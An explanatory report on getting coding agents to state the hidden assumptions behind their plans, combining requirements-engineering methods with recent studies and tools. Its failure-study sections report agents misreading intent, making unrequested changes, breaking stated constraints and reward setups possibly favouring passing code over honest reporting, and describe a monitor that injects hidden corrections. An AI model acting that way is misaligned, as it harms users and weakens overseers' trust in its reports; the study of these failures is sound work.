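# Training coding agents to state the hidden assumptions behind their plans before they act

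## What a coding agent's plan takes for granted

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a repository (the folder of files that make up a software project), edit those files and run commands. A programmer gives it a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report or a sentence about a new feature. The agent then works in a loop, writing out its reasoning, taking an action such as opening a file or running the tests, and reading the result, until it judges the task finished. The request rarely contains everything the work depends on, so the agent fills the gaps with assumptions about what the user wants, how the existing code behaves and what the organisation allows, often without telling anyone. One remedy is to train agents to state these assumptions before they act, while a person can still correct them easily.

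### From request to edits

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them. Agents in those sessions typically read and searched files before changing them. Some tools formally separate these two stages with a plan mode, in which the agent is meant to explore the repository and write a plan of which files it will change, how and why. It is not meant to edit the code until the user approves the plan.

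In Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for users of its coding agent, the engineer asks for a plan that names the files, the order of the work and the tests that will verify it, then keeps correcting the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could carry it out. *Waypoint* (2026), a planning add-on, also instructs the agent to record what it cannot inspect. Fixing a typo doesn't warrant any of this, and Anthropic advises users to skip the plan if they could describe the change in one sentence.

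The argument for stopping here is that changing course before any code exists is, in Anthropic's words, "still a matter of editing a document". Once the agent has started, later edits build on earlier ones, so correcting a wrong assumption means revising all of them.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's success depends on when it receives missing information. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's run. They scored success as the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code-repair tasks from real projects, agents missing the goal of the task scored 0.86 when they received it a tenth of the way through, 0.71 at nine tenths, and 0.46 when they never received it. Across the benchmark, wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the information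 came later. The goal figures rest on only 21 pairings of a task with a model and fluctuate between those points, so the rate of decline is approximate. On a benchmark of shorter tool-use tasks, the score fell much more steeply, from 0.78 at one tenth to 0.39 at seven tenths, which is no better than never receiving the goal.

Their explanation fits in one line. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. Then the value V of supplying it at time t has a ceiling:

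V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

The bound assumes that past actions can't be undone. In a repository, most edits can be undone with extra work, which probably partly explains why late information still helped on the code-repair tasks. At the planning stage the agent hasn't edited anything, so C(t) is about as low as it will ever be.

### An invented example: the export ticket

Suppose a company's customers download their records as a file, and the download fails for the biggest customers. Somebody files a ticket that reads "Stop exports timing out for large customers". A coding agent in plan mode reads the repository and proposes running exports in the background. The server will respond to the customer immediately, then build the file and provide a link when it is ready. The plan lists three files in the repository to change and gives a reason for change for each, meaning the stated facts that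 make changing that file necessary.

- `export.py` handles the customer's request. It queries the database and builds the file while the connection stays open, and the web server cuts any connection after thirty seconds. The new version will record a job and reply immediately.
- `models.py` defines the database tables. No table exists for export jobs, so there is nowhere to keep a job's status or the link to the finished file. Adding one requires a migration, a change to the structure of the live database.
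- `worker.py` runs background tasks. It can send emails but has no task for exports, so without a change nothing would pick up the job.

A reviewer could easily approve this plan because its reasons are true and its changes fit together. But it also depends on three unstated assumptions.

The agent has assumed that the database query causes the timeout. If the slow step is instead uploading the finished file to storage, and `export.py` cancels any upload after ten seconds, the job will fail in the background just as it fails now. Reading and timing the code would show which step causes the timeout.

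The agent has also assumed that callers can accept a delayed response. A business partner's nightly script requests an export and reads the file from the reply. After the change, the reply will contain a job number instead of the file, and the script will break. One colleague knows about the script, but the repository contains no trace of it.

Finally, the agent has assumed that the migration may run in working hours. Company policy forbids this, and the policy lives outside the repository.

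The partner's script and the migration policy each impose a tacit constraint, which is a limit on acceptable changes that people in the organisation know about but have not written down where the agent can find it. A mismatch occurs when an agent's assumption conflicts with a tacit constraint, a fact or the user's intent. This plan contains two mismatches and possibly a third.

### What counts as a hidden assumption

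Any plan leaves many things unsaid, and most of them don't matter. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), which presents a tool for listing the assumptions in generated code, defines an assumption by three conditions: the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but lead to code that behaves observably differently on some input the prompt allows.

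One of Wu's examples is a request for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. The generated code hashes passwords with MD5, which is obsolete, and keeps sessions in memory without a database. The request didn't specify either choice, and others would have met it equally well. Even very short functions can involve such unstated choices. When asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, a model wrote a seven-line function that returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, and an empty list if no pair exists.

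The third condition matters most, because it excludes whatever every acceptable solution would have in common. It is slightly imprecise about what counts as observable behaviour. Wu also counts choosing a fast search over a slow one as an assumption, although both return the same answers on every input, so running time has to count as observable behaviour, as it clearly should for a ticket about timeouts.

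Wu's definition compares a prompt with finished code, in a benchmark whose programs average 10.7 lines. A plan for a real repository needs a wider definition. There is no code yet, so the second condition has to become that some step of the plan depends on the assumption. The third condition, which asks for a permissible alternative, needs a bigger change. It fits the agent's choice to run exports in the background, but not its belief about what in the repository makes them slow, because only one answer to that is true. The useful test for a belief is whether the evidence the agent has gathered leaves another answer open. The same test applies to beliefs about the organisation, such as when migrations may run.

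With those corrections, a hidden assumption is something that a plan or its code relies on, that is stated in neither the request nor the plan, and that could reasonably have been otherwise. Deciding what counts as "reasonably" unavoidably takes judgement. The export plan also relies on the company still having a database next week, but listing assumptions like that would make the one about the partner's script harder to notice.

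### Intent, code and organisation

The three assumptions in the export plan are of different kinds, and the answers are in different places.

| Assumption | Kind | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Callers can accept a delayed response | Intent | With one colleague |
| The database query causes the timeout | Code | In the repository |
| The migration may run in working hours | Organisation | In company policy |

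An assumption about intent fills in what the request left open. A user who writes "Stop exports timing out" might accept getting the file later, or might want the same file in the same reply, only faster. The ticket is therefore an underspecified request, meaning that it fits several solutions that differ in ways the user would care about. An assumption about code concerns how the software works now, and the agent can often check it alone. An assumption about the organisation concerns the rules and arrangements around the software. These are easy to leave out of a request because people in the same organisation share context and talk to each other accordingly, as Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Specifications*.

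These kinds of assumption overlap, so an assumption's kind is only a rough guide to who can correct it. For example, whether a delayed file is acceptable is a question about intent, but the agent's answer is wrong because of an arrangement with an outside company. The person who wrote the ticket may never have heard of the script.

### How often agents depart from what users meant

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 26.95% of the episodes, the agent had misread the developer's intent. In 44.10% of those misreadings, the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. For example, a developer who wanted numbered pages asked only for pagination, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling page. In another 11.56% of the episodes,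 the agent misdiagnosed the project, most commonly because it acted before it had looked at enough of it. These two groups correspond fairly well to mistaken assumptions about intent and about code.

In the largest group, 38.33% of episodes, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated, and listing assumptions does not directly address ignored instructions. The groups overlap because one episode can carry several labels. No group covers mistakes about the organisation, and the method would miss many of them because it counts only what a developer complained about in the chat. If a partner's script broke overnight, the user would still appear satisfied in the session log. The overall rate of such episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026.

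*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 42,900 agent runs at Meta. Language models acting as classifiers found some misbehaviour in 29.2% of the runs, including agents stuck in loops and agents that kept calling tools incorrectly. The categories closer to this report's subject are failing to follow the user's instructions or intent, at 15.95%, and making changes nobody requested, at 6.62%. Newer models help somewhat. The rate of failing to follow instructions or intent was 18.69% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% for its newer Claude Opus 4.5, though later models have since overtaken both.

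Wink is a repair system. A second model reads the record of the run at intervals, checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour, and inserts a correction, hidden from the user, into the agent's conversation. Among cases that needed only one correction, Nanda and colleagues report that the agent recovered in about 91%, meaning that it made progress and did not repeat the fault in the next steps. This works well when the agent drifts from what the user wrote. But the second model has access only to the record of the run, and in the export example the partner's script is not in that record.

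### Asking the user or stating the assumption

Stoica and colleagues describe two simple remedies for an ambiguous request. In their example, a user who wants to drive from Venice, California to Paris, Texas asks, "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" The model can ask which cities the user means and how they intend to travel. Or it can answer that the flying time from Venice, Italy to Paris, France is an hour and fifty minutes, so that the user can see what it assumed and rephrase.

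In the export case, the agent could ask the user a clarifying question, one meant to obtain information missing from the request, such as "Does anything other than the web page call the export address?" Or it could write in the plan, "This assumes that every caller can accept the file later." This is disclosure, which means stating an assumption so that a reviewer can confirm or reject it. Disclosure lets the agent finish the plan without waiting for an answer, but it only helps if the right person reads it. It has a modest advantage here because a plan can circulate and may reach the colleague who knows about the script, while a question goes to the user. For the database query, the agent can check for itself, so neither asking nor disclosing is the obvious first step.

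Coding agents seldom ask for clarification unprompted. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code did so in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of their prompts. Many of those objections must concern ordinary bugs that no question would have prevented, but the gap is wide. Stoica and colleagues expected that getting agents to state their assumptions might take further training.

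### How training and testing work

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the output its developers want, so that it learns to produce similar output. For a coding agent, an example might pair a ticket and a repository with a plan that lists its assumptions.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical score called a reward for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences between outputs or from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Tang and colleagues suspect that current rewards favour working code over respect for constraints and honest reporting, which are harder to measure.

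A simulated user is a language model that has the full requirements and answers the agent's questions during training or testing. Gulati and colleagues used one that supplied the missing information whenever an agent asked. A real user, such as the author of the export ticket, may not have the answer.

A model judge is a language model that grades questions, answers or disclosures in place of a person. It makes large studies affordable but makes its own errors. The judge that Tang and colleagues used matched expert labels 82% of the time on average, but only 72% on the cause of an episode, so their figure for gaps in the request is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest.

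The standard test of coding ability has been SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real GitHub issue and grades its edit with tests. Some tests failed before the fix and must now pass, and others passed before and must still pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset that people had checked to remove vague issues and tests that accepted only one particular solution. The subset has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

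In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the subset increasingly contaminated, because models had seen its problems in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Better tests would not remove a more basic difficulty with hidden assumptions. Epoch AI notes that the selection of issues for SWE-bench Verified favours clearly written ones. An agent can therefore score well on the benchmark with little practice at noticing what a request leaves out, and the export plan's code would pass the tests as long as none of them imitated the partner's script.

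## How requirements engineers find unstated assumptions

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve and what must be true of its surroundings for it to succeed. Requirements engineers have long dealt with unstated assumptions, because the people who build software are usually not the people who use it. A coding agent can apply some of their methods alone, but others require a person who has the missing knowledge.

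### The world, the specification and the requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave an influential account of the problem in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They distinguish three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines for its students. A requirement, R, expresses how the customer would like the world to be. Domain knowledge, W, describes how the world is, whatever the software does. A specification, S, describes what the software should do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly. The engineers have finished their job when

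W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together. Zave later wrote that, when it comes to requirements, the environment is "the only thing", because what the customer wants is always a change outside the computer.

The plan to run exports in the background fits this scheme. For any caller c, meaning a person or program that requests an export:

- R: if c requests an export, c eventually has the file.
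- S: if c requests an export, the server eventually provides a link to the finished file.
- W: if the server provides a link to c's file, c collects the file.

S and W together imply R. When someone using the website clicks the link, all three statements hold. But the business partner's nightly script never follows the link, so W is false for that caller and the partner doesn't get the file. Every test of S still passes, because the server provides the link as S requires.

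The ticket gives at least a rough version of R, and the plan's steps amount to S. W is the easiest part to leave out of a plan. For a change to an existing system, W also has to cover the code that stays the same, since the new code depends on how that code behaves.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car controller that releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up. The designers want the brake to release when the driver wants to set off, so they assume that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning can also speed up the engine. The controller would then release the brake, as specified, even though the driver did not want to move.

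Van Lamsweerde's version of the entailment requires all the statements to be consistent with each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. He also separates assumptions by what people can do about them. An expectation prescribes how a person or device outside the software should behave, for example that a driver should press the pedal. The software can't enforce it, but an organisation might, for example by writing a procedure. A domain hypothesis, such as "nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees", only describes the world.

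The export plan assumes that callers will follow the link. This is an expectation, and the company could make it true by getting the partner to rewrite the script. The plan also assumes that the database query causes the timeout, which is a description, so if that is false, no agreement with anybody will fix the plan.

### Assumptions between parts of a system

In 1971, David Parnas made a related point about a program's modules, the parts that different people can work on separately. As he restated it in *Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, the connections between modules "are the assumptions which the modules make about each other". Programmers commonly describe these connections as the calls and data that pass between modules, which Parnas thought dangerously incomplete. A programmer can change one module without changing the others only if the change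 violates none of the assumptions they make about it.

By this rule, the agent's plan changes the connection between the export code and the partner's script, although the request's address and form stay the same. The script relies on the file being in the reply.

Real systems contain many connections that nobody designed. A Hadoop developer gave an example in a reply to *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), Adrian Colyer's summary of Parnas's paper. Hadoop stores and processes data across many machines. Its code for writing files happened to be safe for several threads to use at once, although Java's specification didn't require that. HBase, a database that runs on Hadoop, depended on this. When Hadoop's developers added encryption, the new code wasn't safe in this way, and HBase broke. The developer said the team learns of such dependencies when people complain.

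Parnas's remedy was to restrict information. He argued that good programmers use whatever they know, so a programmer who can see how another module works inside will rely on details that its owner plans to change. In a comment on Colyer's summary, he confirmed that he would still give other teams documentation of the interface instead of the source code. Coding agents, by contrast, normally explore the repository before planning. This lets them check many assumptions that a person would have to guess, but it probably also leads them to rely on incidental details of the current code.

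An assumption can also be true when engineers make it and become false when they reuse the code elsewhere. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the example of software that unlocks a door when someone enters a password. It keeps unauthorised people out of an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them secret. The same software would fail completely in a care home whose residents forget their passwords and share them. Easterbrook therefore recommends recording a design's assumptions about its surroundings.

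The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, according to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's position and motion. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the number grew too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a moment earlier.

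Engineers had considered this kind of failure. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no direct reference to this justification in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the requirements lacked the information needed to expose the conflict. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running because of a requirement from Ariane 4.

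The board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, and checking each one against the limits on the equipment's use. The case also shows that reviewers can miss an assumption even when it has been recorded. Someone had made this one deliberately and others had agreed to it, but the record was not where a reviewer of the code would look.

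### Why people leave out what they know

Many of the facts in W are in people's heads. Requirements engineers call such knowledge tacit when the person who has it has not expressed it or cannot. They classify it using former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's categories of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) added a fourth category, the unknown known, which is something that one person, such as a customer, knows but withholds from another, such as the analyst writing the requirements.

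They list several reasons why people withhold knowledge. People may do it deliberately because they see some advantage in it. They may also not realise that the knowledge is valuable to anyone else, try to explain it and fail, or be unaware that they have it. The colleague who knows about the partner's script most likely doesn't realise that this knowledge would be useful to others. To somebody who has dealt with the partner for years, the script is just part of how exports work, and a ticket about timeouts gives them no reason to mention it.

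This scheme helps explain when asking questions works. The agent may know that it doesn't know which step of the export is slow. That is a known unknown, which the agent can investigate or ask about. The script is an unknown known. To ask about it directly, the agent must first suspect that some callers are programs. If the agent instead writes "every caller can collect the file later" in its plan, the colleague can object even if nobody has thought to ask about programs.

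Requirements engineers draw out tacit knowledge with techniques such as interviews, workshops, scenarios (stories of somebody using the system) and observation of people at work. *Knowns and Unknowns*, by Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, describes what observation added at DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships. DNV was replacing the software used by its roughly 1,000 surveyors. Its developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested the new software with them every two or three months.

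Two of the researchers then accompanied seven surveyors on the job for more than 80 hours. The surveyors preferred to phone colleagues about problems and ignored the chat function designed for this. The fault-reporting tool worked, but awkward menus and illogical names kept surveyors from using it as intended. Surveyors also described their work as simpler and more orderly than it was. In fact, they adapted each inspection to the ship and relied heavily on gut feeling.

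The developers knew they lacked knowledge of the surveyors' work, but they sometimes filled the gaps with their own logic instead of asking, much as coding agents do.

This is good evidence that workshops and user tests can miss things that matter. But it comes from one company with no comparison group, so it doesn't establish how much observation finds per hour compared with other techniques. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge that observation is expensive and depends partly on luck. They also acknowledge that earlier research tended to accept that no technique had an advantage over structured interviews.

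An agent can't follow the partner's staff around their office, but it can sometimes observe them indirectly. If the company gives it access to the web server's logs, it may find that something other than a browser requests an export at the same time every night. The agent couldn't learn from the logs what the partner does with the file or what the company has promised, but it would have a reason to ask.

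### Obstacle analysis

Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, start from the observation that first drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal. Their method looks systematically for the ways in which a statement could fail. Let G be a goal or an assumption, and Dom the set of known facts about its surroundings. A condition O is an obstacle to G if

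{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G, and O is consistent with Dom.

In words, O together with the known facts implies that G is false, and the known facts do not rule O out.

They illustrate this with an example that Michael Jackson introduced after an aircraft incident. The braking logic enables reverse thrust, which slows the plane after landing, only if the wheels are turning. Its designers assume that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The analyst negates this assumption to get "the plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning", then asks what must be true for the wheels to turn. The wheels must be out, they must not be blocked, and the plane must not be aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). The failure of any of these conditions is an obstacle. Van Lamsweerde thinks that such an assumption, which is false when a plane aquaplanes, may explain a serious incident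 in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain.

In the export plan, the natural assumption to analyze is W, that callers will collect their files through the link. The analysis has four steps.

1. **Negate the assumption.** Some caller requests an export and the server provides a link, but the caller never collects the file.
2. **Find conditions that would make the negation true.** The caller could be a program that only reads the first reply. The link could expire before the user opens it, or go to an email address that nobody reads. Each condition has to be possible given the known facts. If the server keeps every link valid until somebody uses it, the agent can strike out expiry.
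3. **Assess the conditions.** How likely is each one, and how bad would it be? Nightly requests in the logs would make a program likely, but somebody who knows the partner has to judge the damage.
4. **Change the plan or add a safeguard.** The old address could continue to return the file in its reply, while the website uses a new address for background exports. Or the server could alert staff when nobody has collected a file within a day.

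Keeping the old address prevents the obstacle, at least for this script, while the alert only limits the harm. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also let the analyst weaken the goal, for example by promising background exports only to people who use the website. They advise against choosing a remedy too early, because an obstacle can turn out to threaten other goals.

The analysis could go on forever, so they recommend an exhaustive search only for the most important goals, such as safety and security. For other goals, the analyst stops when the remaining obstacles are acceptable. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, regard the final step, changing the requirements, as crucial because finding an obstacle achieves nothing without it.

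The method's inventors clearly state an important limit. In the runway example, the list of three obstacles is complete only if wheels that are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning always turn, which depends on facts about the world. An agent can therefore reason flawlessly and still omit the obstacle that matters because it lacks the fact needed to derive that obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier assessed their techniques on an ambulance dispatching system whose failures were already public, so hindsight may have made the right obstacles easier to find.

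### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

Analysing every assumption in this way would take far too long. Assumption-based planning, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army, helps planners choose which ones to analyse. James Dewar describes the method in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Planners start with an existing plan and identify what it depends on.

Planners first look for load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would force a substantial change to the plan. They then ask which of these are vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make them fail during the life of the plan. The export plan assumes the company will still have a database, which is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable. It may also assume that users prefer an email to an on-screen message. That could easily be wrong, but correcting it would take only a few lines of code. The assumption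 that every caller can collect the file later is both load-bearing and vulnerable, so it deserves the most attention.

Dewar's method provides three responses to such an assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is becoming less likely to hold, such as a growing number of links that nobody opens in the export example. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, for example by asking the partner to update its script before the release. A hedging action prepares for the assumption's failure, for example by keeping the old export code behind a switch.

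The method was designed for plans that cover many years, in which assumptions fail because the world changes. In a coding plan, an assumption is more often false from the start, and an agent may be able to check it immediately by reading the code or asking a colleague. Signposts are therefore less useful to an agent than to an army. The test for a load-bearing assumption carries over much better. An agent can suppose that an assumption is false, rewrite the plan accordingly and see how much of it stays the same.

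### Why teams seldom record assumptions

Software teams rarely record their assumptions. For *A Survey on Software Architectural Assumptions* (2016), Yang, Liang and Avgeriou asked 112 practitioners in China about assumptions concerning a system's architecture, or overall structure. The respondents considered these assumptions important, but only a few had identified and recorded them in their own projects, mainly, they said, because they lacked methods, tools and guidelines. They also understood the term "architectural assumption" in different ways, which makes it harder to agree on what to record. Incentives probably matter too, because one person does the work of recording an assumption and someone else benefits years later.

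*SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which practitioners at 109 of 228 companies ranked incomplete or hidden requirements among their five most important requirements problems. It also cites a study of failures that occurred when a network split into parts that couldn't communicate. Developers took 205 days on average to resolve the failures caused by design flaws, compared with 81 days for those caused by implementation flaws.

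A language model can do much of the work of writing assumptions down, but it also removes some of the chances people had to notice them. Conventional development moves from requirements to design to code, and someone can find an ambiguity at each step. Wu points out that a model that turns a request directly into code performs these steps at once and out of sight. A written plan gives people back one of those chances to find an ambiguity.

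### What an agent can do alone

Easterbrook divides the question of whether a system will do its job into four checks. Two of them are matters of verification:

- Does the program satisfy its specification?
- Does the specification satisfy the requirements, provided that the stated facts about the world are true?

The other two are matters of validation:

- Has anyone missed a requirement?
- Has anyone missed or misunderstood a fact about the world?

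An agent can do a lot of verification without help. It can test code against S, write out the argument from W and S to R, and notice any statements the argument depends on but the plan omits. It can trace which modules in the repository rely on the one it plans to change. It can also negate an assumption, propose obstacles from general knowledge, and estimate how much of the plan would fail if the assumption were false. None of this requires knowing about the partner's script. Writing out the export argument is enough to expose "callers collect the file through the link" as a missing premise.

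Validation means determining whether that premise is true. If the repository doesn't contain the answer, the agent needs a document or a person who knows. Someone also has to choose between remedies with different drawbacks. For example, keeping the old address means extra maintenance for the company, while changing the partner's script puts the work on the partner.

*SLR-Eval* measures how well agents find the flaws in a design when they have plenty of written material. Large open-source projects ask contributors to propose major changes in a public document, which experienced developers review before anyone writes the code. The researchers turned 58 of these proposals into tasks, drawing on seven projects including Linux, Python and Kubernetes. Each agent receives the original proposal, the code from that time and earlier proposals, and must list the proposal's flaws and suggest revisions.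 Model judges compare the answers with 1,726 criteria that the researchers drew from the real reviews, giving more weight to important flaws.

One task concerns a proposal for Kubernetes to start groups of related processes together, so that no group holds some of the machines it needs while waiting for the rest. The proposal let each application choose how long its group could wait. Reviewers objected that in Kubernetes, cluster administrators control how applications share a cluster, and that an application that chose a long wait could block all the others. The contributor had in effect assumed that applications were allowed to make this decision, which is the same sort of mistake as scheduling a migration in working hours.

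The best of the 23 agents tested, which ran Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1. All the agents missed the same 35.6% of the criteria. A perfect score would require matching every valuable point raised by a group of expert reviewers, 15 on average, so a single human expert would presumably also score well below 1. The judges also gave no credit for valid criticisms that the reviewers hadn't made. The low score therefore doesn't show that agents are worse than an individual reviewer.

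Agents did worst on criteria about scope, rationale and high-level design decisions, where they averaged 11.1%, although these made up 14.0% of the deficiencies that experts raised. Hamblin, Song and colleagues also examined the 26 coding benchmarks that developers used for 39 major model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of the benchmarks, the agent receives a specification that the benchmark treats as correct and complete.

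## Extracting assumptions from plans and code

An assumption has to be identified before an agent can check it, ask about it or state it. Researchers have tried two ways of finding assumptions with language models. One is to have a model list the choices in its own output, and the other is to sample several solutions and see where they behave differently. Older work on AI planning suggests working backwards from the goal and asking what each step of a plan depends on.

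### Asking a model what it decided

AssumptionMiner, which Wu presented in July 2026, prompts a model to audit finished code for choices the user never made. The prompt contains the original request and the code. In the first phase, the model lists every design decision that the request did not require and names at least one realistic alternative to each. In the second, it turns the list into records in a fixed format that other software can process.

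Each record contains a description of one assumption, a reason the model might have made it, and the alternatives. It also includes a confidence between 0 and 1, a severity of low, medium or high, and one of six categories.

| Category | Example | Tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The list is never empty | 86% |
| Error policy | Return an empty list instead of raising an error | 81% |
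| Performance | Use a lookup table instead of a slow scan | 76% |
| Data format | Return the positions of the numbers, not the numbers | 75% |
| Persistence | Keep sessions in memory | 4% |
| Security | Hash passwords with MD5 | 3% |

The tool then links each record to lines of code. It parses the code into parts such as assignments and function calls, and looks for parts that fit the record's category and contain one of its keywords. It narrows each match to as few lines as it can. If the developer changes an assumption, for example from MD5 to the stronger bcrypt, a model rewrites only the linked regions, with five lines of context on either side.

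Neither the linking nor the rewriting works very well yet. For assumptions that people had checked, the tool found roughly the right lines 56.9% of the time, slightly less often than plain keyword matching (60.6%). Having a model choose the lines raised this to 64.2%. Targeted rewriting made smaller changes than having a model edit the whole program in place (average edit distance 0.244 versus 0.306, where 0 means no change). But one program in six no longer compiled after targeted rewriting, mainly because assumptions depend on each other, whereas every program compiled after in-place editing. Switching to bcrypt, for instance, can invalidate the code that handles a wrong password, which the tool leaves unchanged. For now, editing the whole program seems the safer way to apply a correction, and the list of assumptions is useful with either method.

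### How accurate the lists are

Wu tested the extraction on 30 new tasks and 150 from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short Python exercises. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the reference list of 676 assumptions. Two developers checked the entries for the new tasks and kept 109 of 111.

Precision is the share of the listed assumptions that are correct. Recall is the share of the reference assumptions that the tool found. F1 combines them:

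F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a program contains four assumptions and a tool lists five, three of which are correct, the tool's precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67.

The result depends heavily on what counts as correct. Under the lenient, category-level rule, a listed assumption is correct if the reference for that task has an assumption in the same category that has not already been matched. Under this rule, the best score from models that did not help write the reference was 0.816, from a combination of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

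This number means very little because four of the six categories each occur in at least three quarters of the tasks. Given the frequencies in the table above, a program that listed one assumption from each of those four categories for every task, without reading the code, would score about 0.82.

The stricter, decision-level rule also requires the two descriptions to refer to the same decision. Software judges this by how similar the descriptions are in meaning, using a threshold that agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs. Under this rule the combined models scored 0.66. They listed 689 assumptions, about a third of which matched nothing in the reference, and they missed about a third of the reference. They typically missed assumptions such as the one in the line `users = {}`, which means the program keeps its users in memory. A typical invented assumption was that login tokens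 expire after an hour, although the code contained no expiry.

A pilot on the 30 new tasks compared several prompts at the category level. The two-phase prompt scored 0.59, ordinary step-by-step reasoning 0.56, and a plain request for a list of assumptions 0.41. Asking the model to write the clarifying questions it would ask before coding scored 0.37. Wu says these questions scored lowest because they are hypothetical, whereas an audit concerns what the code does. That is plausible, but the scoring also favours the audit, because a good question about something absent from the reference counts as a mistake. The gap between 0.41 and the two higher scores is more informative, and suggests that a model should reason about the code before it lists anything.

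A deeper problem with the reference is that the two developers, one of whom was Wu, judged whether GPT-4o's entries were valid but were not asked to look for assumptions it had missed. Recall therefore measures how much of GPT-4o's list another model recovers. The programs are also very short, and the benchmark has only five security assumptions and eight about persistence, too few to show much about either.

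Most importantly for planning, the tool works on finished code, so these scores don't measure how well a model would find assumptions in a plan. The prompt would need little change to audit a plan instead, and the planning add-on Waypoint already includes an extraction pass. On the export plan, a model would quite likely list "reply at once with a job number" and give "return the file in the reply" as the alternative. It would be less likely to list the assumption that the migration may run in working hours, because none of the six categories covers an organisation's rules.

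### Comparing several solutions

A model's account of its choices may be wrong, but running the code shows what it does. *Intent Formalization*, a 2026 paper, illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." Suppose a model writes two programs for it. Given [1, 2] and [2, 3], both return [2]. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 3], one returns [1] and the other returns [1, 1]. The second pair of lists shows that the request left open whether to keep duplicates.

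Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, turned this into an early method for deciding when to ask a question.

1. A model writes some test inputs. Software then produces many more by making small changes, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the same request.
3. The software runs every program on every input. If all the outputs agree, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
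4. If they disagree, it groups the programs by their outputs and gives the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user.
5. The software adds the answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

GPT-4's first-attempt success rate on MBPP tasks rose from 70.96% to 80.80% when ten people answered the method's questions. GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every request, reached 73.77%. The method flagged 140 of 427 requests as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. However, the participants could read the test cases, including the expected outputs, while they answered. People making real requests don't have these, so the gain is probably an overestimate.

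TiCoder, another early system, shows the user a concrete case instead of a question in prose. It generates programs and tests, and each test pairs an input with a proposed output. According to *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), the user marks the top-ranked test as consistent with their intent, inconsistent with it, or undefined if the program should never receive that input. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) gives an algorithm in which accepting a test removes every program that disagrees with it, and rejecting a test removes every program that agrees. In the example above, a user who rejects [1, 1] eliminates the programs that keep duplicates.

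*Intent Formalization* (2026) summarises a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. The effect is large, but the group was small and worked on benchmark exercises.

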